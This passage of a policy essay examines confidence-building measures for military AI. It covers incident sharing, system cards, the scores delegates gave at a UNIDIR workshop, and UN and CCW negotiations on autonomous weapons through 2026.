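Horowitz and Scharre base their International Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the 1972 rules at sea and on the much older law of naval prizes. Prize law governed which ships captains far from home could attack, how they could use force and how they had to treat crews. Autonomous weapons also operate for a time without orders, so Horowitz and Scharre want similar rules for them, backed by consultations and possibly a hotline. They also suggest that weapons could use lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, though a state might send false signals.

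Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that states have their own reasons to follow. A government could announce that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires at them first. If every government did this, nobody would gain by shooting first unless they wanted a war. But the rule depends on ships detecting attacks correctly. A ship that misclassified a flash as gunfire would fire first even though it was following its instructions.

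Prize law also shows how such rules can fail. Submarines in the First World War could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and navies turned to unrestricted submarine warfare. An autonomous weapon that has to identify itself or wait before firing could face the same disadvantage, so the proposal is more convincing for peacetime patrols than for battle.

Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, suggests borrowing from less prominent parts of the Vienna Document. States would include AI in the information they exchange about defence budgets, weapons purchases and doctrine. They would use the document's contact points to explain hazardous incidents, and its communications network to collect reports of them. They would also demonstrate new weapons that use AI. For example, an army could show foreign officers how an armoured vehicle navigates without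 sharing its code or training data.

Miotto argues that a neighbour may care more about why a state has sent a drone to the border than about how well its software works. That makes sense when the neighbour fears a change in military policy, but less so once the drone has crossed the border, because the neighbour then needs to know whether the software failed. A demonstration would not help much, since the army giving it would choose the route and the weather. The incident contacts would be more useful, and states outside Europe could set up their own without waiting for a revision of the Vienna Document.

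Romansky draws on the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which excludes systems made only for military use. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets stricter duties for high-risk uses. Romansky recommends that talks on military AI similarly turn broad principles into specific requirements, sort uses by risk, give companies and experts a formal role, and create an oversight body. This could help states agree on unacceptable uses, as Puscas suggests. The Act is a weaker model for building trust between enemies, because EU members already share courts and binding law. Romansky accepts that an international body probably couldn't punish violations.

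The 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab addressed the role of companies more directly. Participants proposed measures that AI developers or governments could adopt, including incident sharing, joint red-teaming, watermarks on AI-generated content and system cards. A system card describes what a system is for, where it fails and what testers found when they attacked it. Shoker and colleagues argue that developers can publish this without revealing enough for others to copy the system. They also point out that companies already share some safety research while keeping their work on performance private.

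Miotto doubts that states would publish system cards for their most advanced military AI, because no army wants to reveal its weaknesses to an enemy. Shoker and colleagues recognise that outsiders may be unable to check a card, and that rivals could exaggerate or understate what their models can do. They recommend joint red-teaming alongside the cards. Red-teaming would give outsiders better evidence but would require the access that armies are least willing to grant. System cards are therefore more realistic for commercial models that armed forces also use than for secret weapons software.

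Incident sharing avoids some of these difficulties because a company or an army can describe a failure without giving outsiders access to the whole system. Workshop participants did not settle what would count as an incident or why anyone would report one honestly. They noted that other industries remove names from reports or use a trusted third party. These methods protect the reporter but would not help a government that needs to know immediately whose drone has crossed its border.

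### The danger of expecting too much

Marie-France Desjardins warned in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996) about the obstacles to agreeing on CBMs and the risks of overselling them. With military AI, overselling could do harm if a government deployed a poorly tested weapon because it believed a hotline would contain any accident. It could also lead governments to measure success by the number of forms filed or meetings held, even if their rivals trusted them no more than before.

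Puscas concedes that CBMs have not always succeeded or achieved as much as states intended, but argues that they can be highly effective when states have shared interests and a feasible way of carrying them out. In the Cuban crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid nuclear war, but slow and confusing messages made this harder. Their experience is the best answer to the objection that states with shared interests would probably avoid war anyway, and that the measures get credit for good relations that already existed.

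Governments may still share too few interests to agree on some measures. Horowitz and Scharre observe that the United States, China and Russia do not clearly have common interests in cyberspace, which makes agreed rules hard to design. With AI, all three could want to avoid an accidental war but disagree about whether to slow down the weapons that might cause one. They would then have a reason to answer each other's calls, but not to accept the same limits on those weapons.

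## What states said, and where the proposal fits in UN talks

In late May 2024, UNIDIR put Puscas's ten suggestions to government delegates at a closed workshop. The institute chose which states to invite, and states from every UN regional group attended. Puscas reports the discussion without saying which country took which view. The delegates wanted to keep talking about CBMs for AI, but they disagreed about how far to commit themselves and where to hold the talks.

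### How delegates scored the suggestions

Several suggestions came with two ways of carrying them out, so delegates had 16 options to score. They scored each one twice, from 1 (none) to 4 (high). Acceptability meant whether the option was politically acceptable and feasible, and impact meant how much good they expected it to do. These are the average scores for eight of the options:

| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
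|---|---|---|
| Commit to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish lessons from testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Promote Track II exchanges | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Military talks on escalation scenarios | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Limits for particular uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New international safety mechanism | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| New GGE on CBMs | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates found it easiest to accept measures that a government can carry out at home or leave to its scientists. Puscas suggests that national strategies scored highest because a government gives up little politically by adopting one. She also suggests that delegates expected less impact from them because a strategy does less to build confidence abroad.

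Options that involve commitments between states or a new body tended to score higher for impact than for acceptability. Limits on particular uses of AI got the highest impact score. Puscas thinks they may have scored lower for acceptability because they would end in a politically binding document. Military talks, which also deal with high-risk situations but involve only dialogue, scored well on both measures. One exception to the pattern is meetings of technical experts, which delegates rated slightly higher for impact (3.3) than for acceptability (3.1), although they need neither a commitment nor a new institution.

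The score for military talks is the most encouraging result for Puscas's case, because officers could use these talks to learn how a rival would interpret a stray drone. But the option did not specify which countries would take part, so a delegate could favour yearly talks in general and still represent a government that would refuse to hold them with its main rival.

Delegates rated funding the training of legal weapons reviewers as more acceptable (3.3) than publishing how their own governments conduct such reviews (3.0). Puscas says this may mean that states are less willing to share information about their own procedures. If so, that is a problem for her transparency measures, because general descriptions of procedures are about the least sensitive information an army could disclose.

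The new GGE came last on both scores. Delegates gave better scores to expert meetings and Track II exchanges on the same subject, so Puscas warns against reading the result as a lack of interest in AI safety. Some states may have feared duplicating other talks, and small delegations may not have the staff for another forum. Delegates were also divided, and some gave new international mechanisms high scores.

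Puscas calls the results illustrative and notes that a larger group might have scored the measures differently. Many of the differences between scores are only one or two tenths of a point. Of the 16 impact scores, 13 lie between 3.1 and 3.5, so delegates as a group rated most of the measures about equally useful. The impact scores also reflect what delegates expected, not what any measure has achieved. The averages count every delegate equally, but limits on military AI would depend mostly on the few states with the most advanced systems. Because the workshop was confidential, outsiders can't tell how any particular state scored the measures.

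### Where delegates disagreed

Some delegates wanted to begin with regional measures, which had worked well for cybersecurity. They also pointed out that groups of states were already leading work on military AI outside the UN, and questioned whether the UN should be the main forum. Others argued that if only some regions adopted limits, malicious actors could move to countries without them. They also feared that each small group would develop its own idea of the risks, and that it would be "impossible" to combine these into a common one later.

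Delegates generally saw regional and global talks as complementary, and the better choice probably depends on the risk. Two neighbours can agree on their own about what to do with a stray drone, but a deal between them would do little to stop people from using AI to design biological weapons, because those people could work in another country.

Several delegates wanted states with little AI expertise to get more help than in earlier UN processes. They also wanted countries in the Global South, and states that do not develop AI, to take part from the beginning, partly because some CBMs may eventually become binding rules. Expertise also matters in practice, because a government without specialists can name a contact point, but the person who answers may be unable to find out why a drone's software failed.

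Other delegates worried that talks about CBMs would exaggerate the dangers of AI. They said AI can give armies a better picture of the battlefield and might help protect civilians. They wanted any security talks to address specific risks. There was also a complaint about "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Others replied that parallel talks might be unavoidable on such a complex subject.

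### Whether CBMs would get in the way of a treaty

States had already been debating CBMs in the GGE on LAWS, the Geneva group on autonomous weapons, which scheduled the subject in both 2023 and 2024. Puscas reports that governments with very different aims there support CBMs, but that each describes them in a way that fits its position on a treaty.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted in 2022 that CBMs must not replace a legally binding agreement. Ten delegations, including Argentina and the Philippines, made the same point in their own plan for a treaty. Pakistan went further in 2023, arguing that CBMs are meaningful only in the context of binding rules. Türkiye preferred a step-by-step approach that gave priority to CBMs, to create better conditions for progress. The United Kingdom argued that a treaty alone could not do what CBMs do, and that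 states would need CBMs to implement any treaty they agreed on.

Pakistan and the United Kingdom therefore both expect that a treaty would need CBMs alongside it, but they disagree about how useful CBMs are before a treaty exists. Experience with earlier agreements supports Pakistan's view of written declarations but not its view of hotlines.

Puscas is legally correct that CBMs do not prejudge a treaty, but supporters of a treaty worry about the effect on negotiations. A government that opposes binding rules could point to a voluntary code and say that the problem is under control. Puscas recognises this worry when she explains the middling score for a code of conduct, saying that pro-treaty states may think promoting a code would weaken their position in the GGE.

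Nobody has shown that confidence-building measures have delayed a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the risk that they will depends on the measure. A government could easily offer a code of conduct as a substitute for a treaty, but would find it much harder to do so with a list of telephone contacts.

### Military AI at the General Assembly

Until late 2024, UN talks on military AI dealt mainly with autonomous weapons. That December the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, which asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect views on other military uses of AI. The resolution suited Puscas's proposal better than the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons did, because she is also concerned with software that doesn't fire weapons.

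Guterres received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. A year earlier, 73 states had replied when he asked about autonomous weapons. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) take the difference as a sign that states have better-developed views on autonomous weapons, or more capacity to deal with them.

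The report that Guterres published in June 2025 lists CBMs among 11 priorities that states named for further dialogue. In it, he encouraged governments to consider working out such measures within their own regions, adapted to the particular problems of AI. He also urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. His main recommendation was a dedicated UN process on military AI as a whole, much broader than the GGE on CBMs that Puscas had suggested.

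The Secretary-General's report also records a worry that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the debate. These initiatives include the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The same argument about too many forums had come up earlier at the workshop.

UNIDIR published its own proposals in 2025, and Puscas was one of the six researchers who wrote them. In this ten-step road map, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, recommend a UN process that could, among other things, develop CBMs. They suggest four:

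- voluntary exchanges of information
- advance notice of certain exercises or deployments that involve AI
- joint groups of technical experts from different armed forces, to share good practice on safety
- a system for reporting incidents and near misses

This list is more practical than the 2024 list, and it now specifically includes advance notice and incident reporting. Advance notice could help while a stray drone is in the air. Incident reports are meant to help states learn from accidents together, so they might prevent later accidents but would do little during the one being reported. The road map's four examples still do not include a hotline.

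Persi Paoli and colleagues also want regional organisations, such as the African Union and the ASEAN Regional Forum, to develop CBMs. At the global level, they suggest that states could later turn shared principles into voluntary norms, perhaps as a code of conduct or a political declaration. They say this would not rule out binding treaties on particular uses. They also argue that a general forum on military AI would let specialist talks, such as those on autonomous weapons, stick to their own subject, a point Puscas did not make in 2024. Supporters of a treaty would then have a reason to welcome a second forum, provided their diplomats had time for both.

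In December 2025, the General Assembly took a small step in this direction when it adopted resolution 80/58, calling three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to all states and to companies, academics and campaigners. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against.

The meeting, held on 15–17 June 2026, was the first of its kind under UN auspices (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Its task was to share views on the Secretary-General's conclusions (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta 2026, *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*). It could therefore discuss his advice on regional CBMs, but the General Assembly had not asked anyone to negotiate them. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchanges could lead to a permanent forum that brings the scattered initiatives together,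 but they expect difficulty because the great powers are reluctant to develop norms jointly.

That reluctance matters more for CBMs than for most UN subjects, because a large majority can adopt a resolution without the United States and Russia but can't reassure either country about the other's weapons.

In the autumn of 2026 there were signs that the major powers might talk in other settings. UNIDIR had set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security that summer. Its director, Robin Geiss, said the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had contributed money, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October he announced a forum on military AI as part of the centre but was vague about what it would do. The funding shows interest in the subject but not agreement on any measure, since paying for a research centre commits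 a government to very little.

Geiss also pointed to a September 2026 proposal for the United States and China to set up an AI safety alert system for problems that could threaten national security. The system would be closer to a hotline than anything on Puscas's list. If the two governments adopted it, it would also be another example of rivals agreeing CBMs directly with each other, which some workshop delegates said has often happened.

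### The decision on autonomous weapons

The GGE on LAWS had until the end of 2026 to agree by consensus on elements of an "instrument", a deliberately vague word that could mean a treaty or a political declaration. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for a two-part approach: banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and restricting all others. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to move towards negotiations. Other states thought existing law was enough.

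States still disagreed on how to define autonomous weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most states wanted to drop it so that the rules would also cover weapons that only injure people or damage property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and engage them, which most others thought too narrow. States would have the same disagreements over any CBM that used the GGE's definition.

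The group's working draft had five parts: what counts as one of these weapons, how the law of armed conflict applies, what to prohibit or regulate, other ways to ensure compliance with that law, and who is responsible. None of these headings is about confidence-building. This supports the British argument that CBMs would still be useful alongside a treaty, because a weapon can comply with every rule in the draft and still alarm a neighbour, as the autonomous boats in disputed waters might.

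Some states saw the General Assembly as an alternative to the GGE, since it includes every UN member and can decide by majority. In May 2025, 96 states attended its two days of consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. The consultations also covered security problems that receive less attention in Geneva, such as the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups. Most states still preferred to keep the main talks in Geneva for now.

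In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution that called on states to complete the GGE's work "with a view to future negotiations". The United States opposed it, after supporting the previous year's resolution. In October 2026, 163 states backed a new resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that wants a treaty (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

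On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under the CCW agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They did not firmly commit to restricting these weapons and left open whether future measures would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this "watered-down" result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

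The decision keeps the talks going after more than a decade, but makes the old quarrel over CBMs more pressing. If the rules are voluntary, they could look much like the code of conduct Puscas suggested, leaving the states that want a treaty with the substitute they had warned about. Contact points and advance notice would be easier to agree on, because states could add them to a treaty or a voluntary text, or set them up separately while the talks continue.
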